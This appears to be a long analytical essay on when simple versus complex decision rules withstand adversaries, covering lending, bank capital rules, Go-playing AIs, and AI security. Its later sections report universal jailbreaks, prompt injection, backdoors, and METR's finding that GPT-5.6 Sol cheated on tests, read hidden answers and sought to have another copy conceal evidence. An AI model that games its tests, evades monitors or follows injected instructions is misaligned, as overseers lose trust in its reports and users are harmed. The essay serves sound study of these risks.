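A rule with few cues can be safer if each cue is hard to fake. Suppose a lender gives applicants 3 points for a two-year repayment record and 0.1 points for each of 60 phone habits that good borrowers tend to have. It lends to anyone with at least 4 points. A typical good borrower has the record and 20 of the habits, which add up to 5 points. A typical bad borrower also has 20 of the habits but no record, and so scores 2.

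A bad borrower can reach 4 points by imitating 20 more habits. If each habit costs $1 to imitate and the loan is worth $50 to them, they will do it. If faking a repayment record costs $300, a rule that uses only the record will keep them out even if they know exactly how it works. The phone habits may improve predictions about people who haven't seen the formula, but they also give bad borrowers a cheap way to get a loan.

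Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's experiment in Kenya, which used an app that imitated digital lenders, supports this idea. Their rules relied less on phone habits that were easy to change, and they beat standard machine learning even when the formula was public. This is good evidence for using cues that are hard to manipulate, but not for using few cues. Their method still fitted its weights to data, and it needed extra information about how hard the habits were to manipulate.

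#### Bank regulation

In *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England made the best-known case for simple rules where people try to get around them. International rules on how much capital banks must hold had grown from about 30 pages in 1988 to more than 600. The later versions let large banks use their own models to calculate how risky their assets were, which gave them the means and the motive to make those assets look safe. The simple alternative is the leverage ratio, which divides a bank's capital by its total assets without weighting them for risk. Haldane and Madouros found that among large international banks, the leverage ratio before the 2008 crisis predicted failure better than the risk-weighted measure did.

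The comparison is limited as evidence about opponents because most countries didn't enforce a leverage ratio at the time, so most banks had little reason to manipulate it. If the leverage ratio became the only rule, a bank could satisfy it while replacing safe government bonds with risky loans, because the ratio counts both the same. Haldane and Madouros recognised this danger. A bank that has to meet both a leverage ratio and a risk-weighted requirement can't exploit the weakness of one without being constrained by the other, so combining a simple rule with a complex one may work better than using either alone.

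#### Changing populations and one-off games

*Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (David Hand, 2006) gives another reason to prefer simple methods. Hand argued that simple classifiers capture most of the available accuracy, and that the small extra gains from sophisticated ones often depend on details of the training population that soon change. In records of personal loans, a decision tree at first did better than a simple linear classifier, but its advantage faded with later customers. An opponent also changes the population, so those small gains could disappear in the same way. But Hand's argument mainly concerns gradual change, which may leave a sophisticated classifier no better than a simple one, while an opponent can make either fail almost completely. In Dalvi and colleagues' simulation, the ordinary spam filter, which only added up evidence from separate words, missed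 every spam message once the spammer knew how it worked.

In *A Map of Ecologically Rational Heuristics for Uncertain Strategic Worlds* (2020), Leonidas Spiliopoulos and Ralph Hertwig simulated games between players who met once and might not know all the pay-offs. Simple rules, such as choosing the action with the best average pay-off when all of the other player's moves are treated as equally likely, performed well compared with more elaborate strategic reasoning. This supports premise 3 for encounters in which the other side has its own interests but no chance to study the rule. The same rule can do badly in repeated games. Someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors does no worse than anyone else in the first round, but will lose every later round to an observant opponent.

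#### Easy to repair, easy to learn

Simple rules are quicker to repair. If a rule has three cues, a person can see which one criminals have faked and replace it the same day. Wang and colleagues traced part of KataGo's problem with rings to a few channels in one layer of its network. This gave them a lead for further research, but they could not correct the problem by hand.

The same simplicity helps the opponent. Three yes-or-no cues can combine in only eight ways, so someone who can test all eight knows the whole rule. The cyclic adversary needed more than 2,200 days of computing on one graphics processor to beat KataGo. KataGo's complexity didn't protect it, but it made the first attack take more computing. A simple rule is safest when knowing it doesn't help the opponent, as with the $300 repayment record. If its cues are easy to fake, it may fail sooner than a complex model would.

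### A guarantee that needs no stability

A defender often can't tell in advance whether a simple or a complex rule will keep working. The multiplicative weights method chooses among rules as results come in, and its performance guarantee holds for any sequence of inputs.

Suppose the defender has *N* rules to use over *T* rounds, and each rule starts with a weight of 1. In every round, the defender picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows its answer. Once the right answer is known, the defender multiplies the weight of each rule that got it wrong by *e*^(−*η*), where *η* is a small positive number. The defender's expected number of errors is then at most

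errors of the best single rule + (ln *N*)/*η* + *ηT*/8.

A small *η* makes the defender slow to abandon bad rules, which raises the middle term. A large *η* makes the defender overreact to single errors, which raises the last. The best compromise is *η* = √(8 ln *N* / *T*), and the two terms then add up to

√(*T* ln *N* / 2).

With 10 rules and 10,000 rounds, *η* is about 0.043, so each error reduces a rule's weight by about 4 percent. The defender can expect to make at most about 107 more errors than the best single rule, which is about 1.1 percent of the rounds.

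The proof tracks the total weight of all the rules. If the best rule makes *L* errors, its final weight is *e*^(−*ηL*), and the total can't be less than that. In any round where the defender is likely to err, much of the weight must be on rules that are wrong, so the total shrinks. If the defender's expected errors went far above *L*, the total would fall below the weight of the best rule, which is impossible. This argument holds wherever the inputs come from.

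The number of rules matters little because the limit depends on its logarithm. Using 10,000 rules instead of 10 only doubles the limit, to about 215 errors. A defender can therefore include both simple rules and complex models without first deciding whether premise 3 is true.

The random choice is essential. Suppose two rules always give opposite answers, and an opponent can predict which one the defender will follow. The opponent can then make the defender wrong in all 10,000 rounds, although the better of the two rules is wrong in at most 5,000.

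#### When the opponent adapts to the learner

The guarantee is relative to the best rule on the list, so it helps little if an opponent can fool them all. If one message gets past all ten filters, the defender can be wrong every time and still do no worse than the best filter. This could happen, since several superhuman Go programs shared the cyclic weakness. The defender must also learn the right answer after each round, and a platform can't do that if it never discovers the coded posts it missed. The guarantee is also weak in short contests. Over 100 rounds with 10 rules, it allows about 11 more errors than the best rule makes, or 11 percent of the rounds.

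A less obvious limit is that the guarantee compares the defender with a single rule only on the inputs that actually arrived. An opponent who reacts to the defender's choices might have sent different inputs if the defender had used that rule from the start.

Suppose a bank has a strict rule and a lenient one. If it ever uses the lenient rule, criminals invest in forgeries that fool both rules from then on. If it had always used the strict rule, they would have gone elsewhere. Once the forgeries arrive, both rules fail equally often, so the bank does almost as well as the better rule by the standard measure. Yet a single early choice caused nearly all of its losses. Policy regret is a stricter measure that compares the bank's losses with what they would have been under another rule. Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved in 2012 that no method can guarantee low policy regret against an opponent with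 unlimited memory.

### Secrecy, randomness, retraining and changing models

The remaining defences try to stop an opponent from finding an error or from using it again. *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) shows why preventing reuse matters. Suppose an image classifier errs on 2 percent of ordinary test images, and an opponent may make 10,000 submissions. The opponent submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong, which takes 50 attempts on average, and then submits that image 9,950 more times. The classifier is wrong 99.5 percent of the time. Keeping errors down to 5 percent under this attack would require an ordinary error rate of about 1 in 10,000. Training the classifier to resist altered images doesn't help, because the opponent isn't using any.

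#### Secrecy

A defender can hide the model or limit how often people may query it. These defenses work best when a failed attempt has serious consequences for the attacker. Goodfellow compares a guarded door that uses face recognition with an online detector of fake images. An intruder who keeps returning to the door in different patterned glasses risks arrest, while someone with several anonymous accounts can upload fakes until one passes.

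Keeping a model secret fails as a defence if the opponent can practise elsewhere. An intruder could buy a copy of a commercial face recognition system and test it at home. In Go, the cyclic adversary had trained only against KataGo, yet it won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but people then used the same idea to beat both programs, as well as FineArt, whose code Tencent keeps private. Secrecy therefore gives a model less protection if models that anyone can download have the same weaknesses.

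#### Randomness

Random choices help when each option fails against different attacks. If a guard can watch only one of two gates and chooses by coin toss each night, an intruder who knows the policy will still meet the guard half the time. If the guard followed a fixed schedule, the same intruder could get in every time.

Randomness helps less with classifiers. Suppose a company sends each message to one of five filters at random. A message that fools three of them gets through 60 percent of the time, and a message that fools all five always gets through. Goodfellow points out more generally that a model with fixed probabilities can still give the wrong answer more than half the time on some input, which an opponent can find and reuse. Randomness does slow the opponent's search, because one success no longer proves that an input works reliably.

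#### Retraining

Frequent retraining removes attacks after they have appeared. In Go it worked well against each old attack, but new ones followed. Retraining is therefore useful only to the extent that the defender can update faster than the opponent can search. After 500 days of computing on one graphics processor, the separately trained adversary was winning more than 60 percent of games at 256 visits. With 500 processors in parallel, the same training could take as little as a day. A Go program that its developers update every few months would be too slow against such an opponent, but a spam filter that learns within minutes might be fast enough against a person who writes each variant by hand.

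Retraining also gives opponents a chance to poison the data. Goodfellow adds that engineers can check a model thoroughly before they release it, but they can't yet verify that a training procedure will keep producing reliable updates.

#### Models that change while in use

Goodfellow nevertheless concludes that models must keep changing after release. He calls any fixed model, including one with random outputs, a "sitting duck" once an attacker has found a weak point. His simplest example is a classifier that remembers every input and refuses to answer if it sees the same one again. In the attack with 10,000 images, the opponent could use each error only once, so the rate of wrong answers wouldn't rise above the original 2 percent.

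Goodfellow acknowledges that this defence would easily fail in practice. The opponent can change one pixel so that the image no longer matches, and the defender then has to reject images that are merely similar. Honest users may also send the same input, such as a newsletter that arrives in thousands of mailboxes. An opponent with a copy of the classifier can privately collect 10,000 different inputs that it misclassifies and then use each once, for an error rate of 100 percent. Goodfellow presents the example only as proof that a changing model can sometimes do what no fixed model can. He expects it to work only in combination with other measures, such as limits on queries and requests for the right answer in suspicious cases.

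Tseng and colleagues suggest something similar for Go, in which the program would update while adversaries were still learning to exploit it. All the attacks they report were against frozen programs, so how well this would work is unknown. The best evidence for constant updating comes from commercial spam filters, which catch over 99 percent of spam with help from continual updates. These filters are complex models in a setting full of opponents, where such models should do badly under Gigerenzer's principle.

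### Which premises fail

Premise 1, that complex models predict well only where new cases resemble their data, clearly holds against opponents. KataGo is far better than any person at ordinary Go, but it loses to a weak player in positions that rarely came up in its self-play training.

Premise 2 is also true, but not for the reason Gigerenzer gives. He attributes the unfamiliar cases that defeat a complex model to instability in the setting, which implies that Go should never produce them. But an opponent can find such cases by searching for ones that defeat a particular model, and this can happen in any setting with enough room to search, however stable its rules. Chess and Go are safe examples of a stable world only as long as nobody is trying to exploit a particular program.

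Premise 3, that simple rules lose less than flexible models in such settings, fails as a general claim because it relies on bias and variance averaged over cases that arise by chance, while an opponent chooses cases deliberately. Against an opponent, a rule's performance depends on how hard it is to find an input that the rule gets wrong, how hard it is to use that input, and how soon the defender responds. Simple rules do well when their cues are hard to fake or when the rules can be replaced quickly. Otherwise, their simplicity mostly helps the opponent.

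The case for human judgment is harder to assess. Amateurs easily beat an adversary that defeats KataGo, and novices can learn to defend against it from a short explanation, so people evidently understand something about rings of stones that the programs haven't learned. But human players may seem robust partly because nobody can freeze a copy of a person and play against it for months to find its weaknesses. Criminals who get many attempts at many people, as in payment scams, do find errors in human judgment.

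## Which description fits settings with advanced AI

Developers publish some AI systems for anyone to download and sell access to others, so people can spend months testing ways to fool a fixed copy of many systems, which they can't do with a person. AI systems can also look for weaknesses themselves, either for a criminal or because their training rewarded high scores. Most of the time, though, they do ordinary work, where odd cases turn up without anyone looking for them.

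An advanced AI system can therefore be an opponent's target, serve as an opponent's tool, search without an opponent directing it, or do work that has a long tail. One system may take on all four roles in a day, and we may learn little about the others from evidence about one.

### People who attack AI systems

Developers train commercial language models to refuse dangerous requests, and some add separate programs that monitor conversations. A jailbreak is an input that gets around these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for many kinds of harmful request. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The answers its testers extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

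Better safeguards slowed the testers down. They measured how long an expert needed to get past the protections against biological misuse in two systems released six months apart. The time rose from 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness, to more than seven hours, using a new attack. Assuming an expert's time costs $150 an hour, the cost rose from $25 to about $1,000. That may deter a curious amateur, but it is very little for an organised group, which can reuse the attack until the developer repairs the system.

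The seven-hour result was also for one of the most heavily defended topics, and the same system was often much easier to get past on others. Basic, widely available attacks worked on other recent systems. An opponent who can use any capable model will choose the least protected one, so the weakest safeguards matter more than the average strength of safeguards across the industry.

Agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as browsing websites or running code, give opponents another way to supply inputs. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or database that an agent will read, and the agent may follow them against its user's wishes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, consider these attacks particularly hard to defend against because the text comes from sources that neither the user nor the developer controls. An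 agent can therefore receive an input that an opponent chose even when the user is honest and the request is harmless.

Some attackers can plant a fault in a system instead of having to find one. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) describes a face recognition system with a backdoor that lets in anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. The system otherwise works normally, so random tests would almost never reveal the fault. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but nobody has established whether attackers could do this to a leading system in practice. Some experts think ordinary security measures would prevent it.

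### AI as the opponent's tool

Someone can use AI as a tool for an attack without the AI making an error. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give phishing as an example in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). A model that writes a persuasive email can't tell whether the sender is a marketer or a criminal, because that information exists only in the sender's plans and programs. Each request, taken separately, may be one the model ought to fulfil. The errors that matter are then made by the spam filter and the recipient, and improving the model that wrote the email won't remove them.

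Cyberattacks can be measured better than phishing, because a tester can check whether a program got in. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the best models completed just over 10 percent of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and 50 percent by late 2025. The length of the tasks they could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months. In the 2025 tests, success rates were still low on the second and third of nine stages in one simulated network. In May 2026, the institute reported that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

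Search can become cheaper even if the model stays the same. The UK AI Security Institute improved the instructions and tools around one model, which then reached the same 25 percent success rate while processing about 13 percent as much text. Because the amount of text largely determines the cost, each success cost about an eighth as much.

It is harder to tell how much this has changed real attacks. Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI was helping to make attacks faster and larger in scale, mostly through existing methods rather than new kinds of attack, but that its effect on their frequency was unknown. They think AI contributed to the rise in data theft but was probably secondary to other causes. Some of the recorded increase in attacks may also reflect better detection. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* quotes their statement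 from February 2026 that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported". It also quotes Chris Anley of the security company NCC Group, who says this doesn't remove the risk, because attackers already use AI to find weaknesses with less expertise.

A faster search for old kinds of weakness can do a lot of harm. If attackers used to need two weeks to exploit a newly announced software flaw and now need two days, an organisation that installs patches every Friday goes from mostly safe to mostly exposed, even though the flaw is a familiar kind and the organisation has changed nothing.

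### Systems that exploit flaws in their tests

AI systems also search for weaknesses when nobody has asked them to attack anything. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, found this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR gives a model software tasks and estimates its time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time.

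GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy to improve its result. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

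METR's estimate depends heavily on how it scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. Leaving out the cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so it doesn't settle which estimate is right. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It believed, based on other test scores and the general trend, that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

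This is search without an opponent, and catching it can create a further problem. Suppose a system has 1,000 ways of cheating and a monitor detects 900 of them. If engineers train the system until the monitor reports nothing, the other 100 may remain undetected. METR has a similar worry. It would be more concerned if future models misbehaved much less visibly than GPT-5.6 Sol, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR was reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had detected and shared examples, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. But the incidents OpenAI shared already included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence.

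OpenAI reduced this pressure by not training the model against its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. METR says an ordinary evaluation before release can't establish whether models are merely getting better at evading the monitors, because finding out would require deep access to a company's internal systems. Its evaluation also had limited independence because OpenAI had to approve the published text, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

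### Ordinary errors in open-ended work

Many failures of advanced AI occur without an attack or a search. Bengio and colleagues list examples such as a legal brief that cited a non-existent precedent and an agent that exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside program. In one study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 percent of medical questions without being tricked. That percentage depends on which questions the researchers asked, so it isn't an error rate for ordinary patients.

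Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems had generally become more reliable over the previous year and that companies were using them much more. The systems still commonly made mistakes on complex tasks, and agents failed more often as tasks got longer. Bengio and colleagues found no combination of methods that ensures the reliability critical work requires. They also note that systematic evaluations of agents were few and not standardised, so it is difficult to say how often agents fail in ordinary use.

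Longer tasks make a natural long tail matter more. Suppose 1 step in 1,000 presents an agent with an unusual situation that it handles wrongly. If the steps are independent and the agent never notices its mistakes, the chance of at least one such error is 2 percent in a task of 20 steps, 18 percent in a task of 200 steps and 63 percent in a task of 1,000 steps. An agent that can do a week's work will meet more rare situations per task than a chatbot that answers a single question. It can offset this only by handling each step more reliably or correcting its own errors.

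Agents that work together can pass errors to one another. If they use the same underlying model, they may also fail in the same way, as robotaxis with the same software do. Bengio and colleagues say there is little evidence yet of such shared failures in deployed systems.

METR's results can't fill this gap directly. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, but METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, so those failures include both ordinary mistakes and cases where the model exploited flaws in the tests. Engineers who want to reduce either kind need to tell them apart, because more training on long tasks might correct the mistakes but will also reward the model for exploiting any flaws that remain.

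### How cheap search changes a rare failure

Suppose an AI system gives a harmful answer to one input in a million, and people use it 100 million times a day. It will fail about 100 times a day. If these failures are scattered over unrelated inputs, they form a natural long tail, and the company can decide whether that rate is acceptable.

Now suppose an opponent gains 1 cent from each failure and pays a tenth of a cent for each attempt. A blind search, which tries inputs like those of ordinary users, takes a million attempts on average and costs $1,000. A search a hundred times better takes 10,000 attempts and costs $10. After either search, the opponent can send the successful input repeatedly until the company repairs the system. At 10,000 uses an hour and a profit of 0.9 cents per use, the opponent earns $90 an hour.

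The blind searcher needs about 11 hours to recover the $1,000, while the better searcher needs about 7 minutes to recover the $10. If the company usually repairs a weakness within an hour, blind search loses money, but the better search makes $80 in that hour. The model and its ordinary users are the same in both cases, but better search makes the failure profitable to look for, and the opponent causes 10,000 failures in an hour instead of the usual four.

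If the company makes the system a thousand times more reliable, ordinary failures fall from 100 a day to one every ten days, as the table shows.

| Failure rate | Kind of search | Average cost of finding a failure | Time until the opponent breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | Blind | $1,000 | 11 hours |
| 1 in a million | 100 times better | $10 | 7 minutes |
| 1 in a billion | Blind | $1 million | 15 months |
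| 1 in a billion | 100 times better | $10,000 | 4.6 days |

In this example, reliability also protects against opponents, because rarer errors take proportionally more effort to find. But the better search's advantage might grow as errors become rarer. Under Ford and colleagues' formula for linear image classifiers, a far lower error rate moves the nearest error only modestly further away. An opponent who can tell which changes lead towards an error may therefore find a very rare one with little more effort than a common one.

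The example also assumes that each failure is worth the same small amount. Most errors, such as a wrong date in a school essay, have no value to anyone and will remain part of the long tail however cheap search becomes. Opponents are likely to look first for errors that release money, private data or dangerous information.

### One problem or two?

Hendrycks and colleagues treat rare events and adversaries as separate research problems. For rare events, they want systems that can withstand situations outside past experience, and they note that matching human performance may not be enough, since the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 overwhelmed groups of people too. They also want research on adversaries to go beyond tiny changes to an image and consider obvious or unforeseen attacks. Someone disguising malicious software, for example, only needs the detector to miss it and doesn't have to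 make it resemble a particular harmless program.

They also suggest that the two problems might be unified, because a system built for the worst case an opponent can create may also do better in bad situations that arise by chance. The evidence only partly supports this, since adversarial training made Ford and colleagues' image classifiers better in noise but worse in fog. So far, engineers have had to test for each problem separately.

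Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, argues that designers should treat strong optimisation as security engineers treat an attacker, even when no outsider is attacking the system. Strong optimisation here means a powerful search for whatever plan scores highest. In his view, such a search will find unusual plans, including some that satisfy a stated goal in a way its designers never wanted. A flaw that would almost never matter by chance will matter if the highest-scoring plan uses it.

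In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Yudkowsky distinguishes between blocking every attack one can think of and designing a system whose safety depends on few assumptions. For example, a company can add protections around a file of passwords, or it can store only scrambled versions that are very hard to turn back into passwords. A thief who gets past all the protections gains much less from the scrambled versions.

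METR's results support the first part of Yudkowsky's argument, since a model that wasn't told to attack the tests found flaws in them. The Go experiments support his distrust of repairing weaknesses one by one, because new variants of the attack kept beating the repaired programs. Neither result shows that a system will become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe in this way, or that anyone knows how to build one whose safety depends on few assumptions. Nobody has found a safeguard for language models as simple as scrambling the passwords.

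Narayanan and Kapoor instead treat AI as a normal technology that people can control with methods they have used before. They distinguish accidents, misuse and misalignment. In misalignment, a system acts against the intent of its developer or user although nobody has bad intentions. They want the main defences against both misuse and misalignment placed downstream of the model, such as email filters, secure operating systems and checks on orders for dangerous biological materials.

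They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative because we don't know whether its true risk is above zero. Their argument relies on how organisations adopt technology. If a robot asked to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its makers will shut it down and redesign it. A system would therefore have to behave well in many less important settings before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions.

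This argument holds only if a system's behaviour in earlier settings indicates how it will behave later. Passing early tests is weaker evidence of later behaviour if the system acts differently when it recognises a test, or if developers remove only the misbehaviour they can see. GPT-5.6 Sol is evidence for both sides. METR caught it cheating, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but the cheating also prevented METR from measuring the model's abilities reliably. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and think defenders have an important advantage because they can examine a system's internals. How much that helps depends on how well researchers can interpret those internals.

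*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan treat jobs and misuse separately. They expect AI to affect jobs slowly because organisations take time to change. Their argument about misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and they acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything.

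### Does scale help the attacker or the defender?

The UK AI Security Institute found little sign that larger and more capable models are naturally harder to fool, so greater capability alone may not improve this balance. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

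A weak correlation across models from different companies doesn't prove that capability has no effect, because the companies also put different amounts of work into defence. The institute thinks this work largely determines how strong the safeguards are. It adds that a more capable system may even be easier to attack if the weaker model monitoring it can't follow everything the system does.

Adversarial training can use scale more directly, since a developer with more computing power can find and train against more attacks. In Tseng and colleagues' Go experiments, however, finding the attacks used most of the computing power. Bengio and colleagues list adversarial training among the methods that make failures less likely but do not ensure high reliability.

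Scale also makes old capabilities cheaper. According to the UK institute's 2025 figures, open models, which anyone can download, were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A developer can keep improving the safeguards on a closed model but can't fix copies of an open model that people already have. Users can also cheaply remove an open model's trained refusals. An opponent willing to wait for a comparable open model may therefore avoid a well-defended closed one.

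Strong safeguards can be valuable even if they only delay misuse. If a closed model can help find serious flaws in hospital software, keeping criminals from easily using it for six months gives hospitals time to find and repair those flaws first. The delay does little good if nobody uses that time to make repairs, and it won't stop groups that can already get past the safeguards.

### Benign users, searching defenders and models without aims

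One objection to treating advanced AI as a security problem is that nearly everyone uses it for harmless purposes. Vandenburgh (2023) gives a philosophical version of this objection in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, arguing that we can know something from a model's output only if the output could not easily have been wrong. People can know that an animal is a zebra by looking at it, even though someone could in principle fool them with a painted mule, because such tricks are very unlikely in normal circumstances. By the same reasoning, how likely an attack is where people use a model matters more than whether an opponent could fool it.

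That is a sensible standard, and it explains why a hospital can trust a model with known weaknesses if no attacker can reach it. But a system doesn't meet the standard just because the large majority of its uses are harmless. In the search example, if an opponent sends a successful input 10,000 times a day, attacks will make up only about 0.01 percent of all uses but cause 99 percent of the failures. Easier search also makes attacks likely in places where they used to take too much effort. And since agents read text that strangers wrote, the proportion of honest inputs can be lower than the proportion of honest users.

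Defenders can search for flaws too, and Kapoor and Narayanan think searching has often helped defenders more than attackers. Software engineers have long used automated tools that find flaws at a scale no person could match. Attackers could freely use the same tools, but defenders knew their own systems better and used the tools to repair them. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the change to automated tools wasn't painless and that AI could upset the balance again, leaving schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

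A defender has to search more thoroughly than an opponent. Suppose the failure rate of one in a million comes from 1,000 separate weaknesses, each triggered by one input in a billion. An opponent needs to find only one, which costs $1,000 with blind search or $10 with the better search. A defender needs to find all 1,000, which takes about 7.5 billion blind attempts because the last few are so hard to find. This costs $7.5 million, or $75,000 with the better search.

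The defender's bill is 7,500 times the opponent's with either kind of search. But $75,000 is a small amount for a company whose system has 100 million uses a day, so cheaper search could make a complete repair affordable for the first time. Finding only 90 percent of the weaknesses would cost about $23,000 and would still raise the opponent's cost from $10 to $100.

These calculations assume that each repair works and creates no new weakness. This is often reasonable for conventional software, where a programmer can correct the faulty line, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that short code changes can't make learned models free of errors. The history of automated tools is therefore better evidence about AI that attacks ordinary software than about attacks on AI itself. Defenders such as hospitals and power companies also need assurance that a security tool is reliable before they use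 it, while attackers can accept one that often fails.

A third objection is that calling a model an opponent assumes it has aims, which it may not have. METR's definition of cheating avoids this assumption because it describes only what a model does. A test designer has to remove exploitable flaws whether or not the model has anything like an aim. The word "opponent" could also mislead the designer, since METR believes the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A model might use a forbidden shortcut because the task was unclear, and the right remedy would then be to clarify the task.

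Experiments can help distinguish between these explanations without determining a model's goals. If clearer instructions stop the cheating, the problem was probably how the task was specified. If the model still cheats, but mainly when it has information suggesting that no monitor will notice, better wording won't be enough. Engineers would then have to limit the system's access and include tests that it can't distinguish from ordinary work, as they would for a human opponent.
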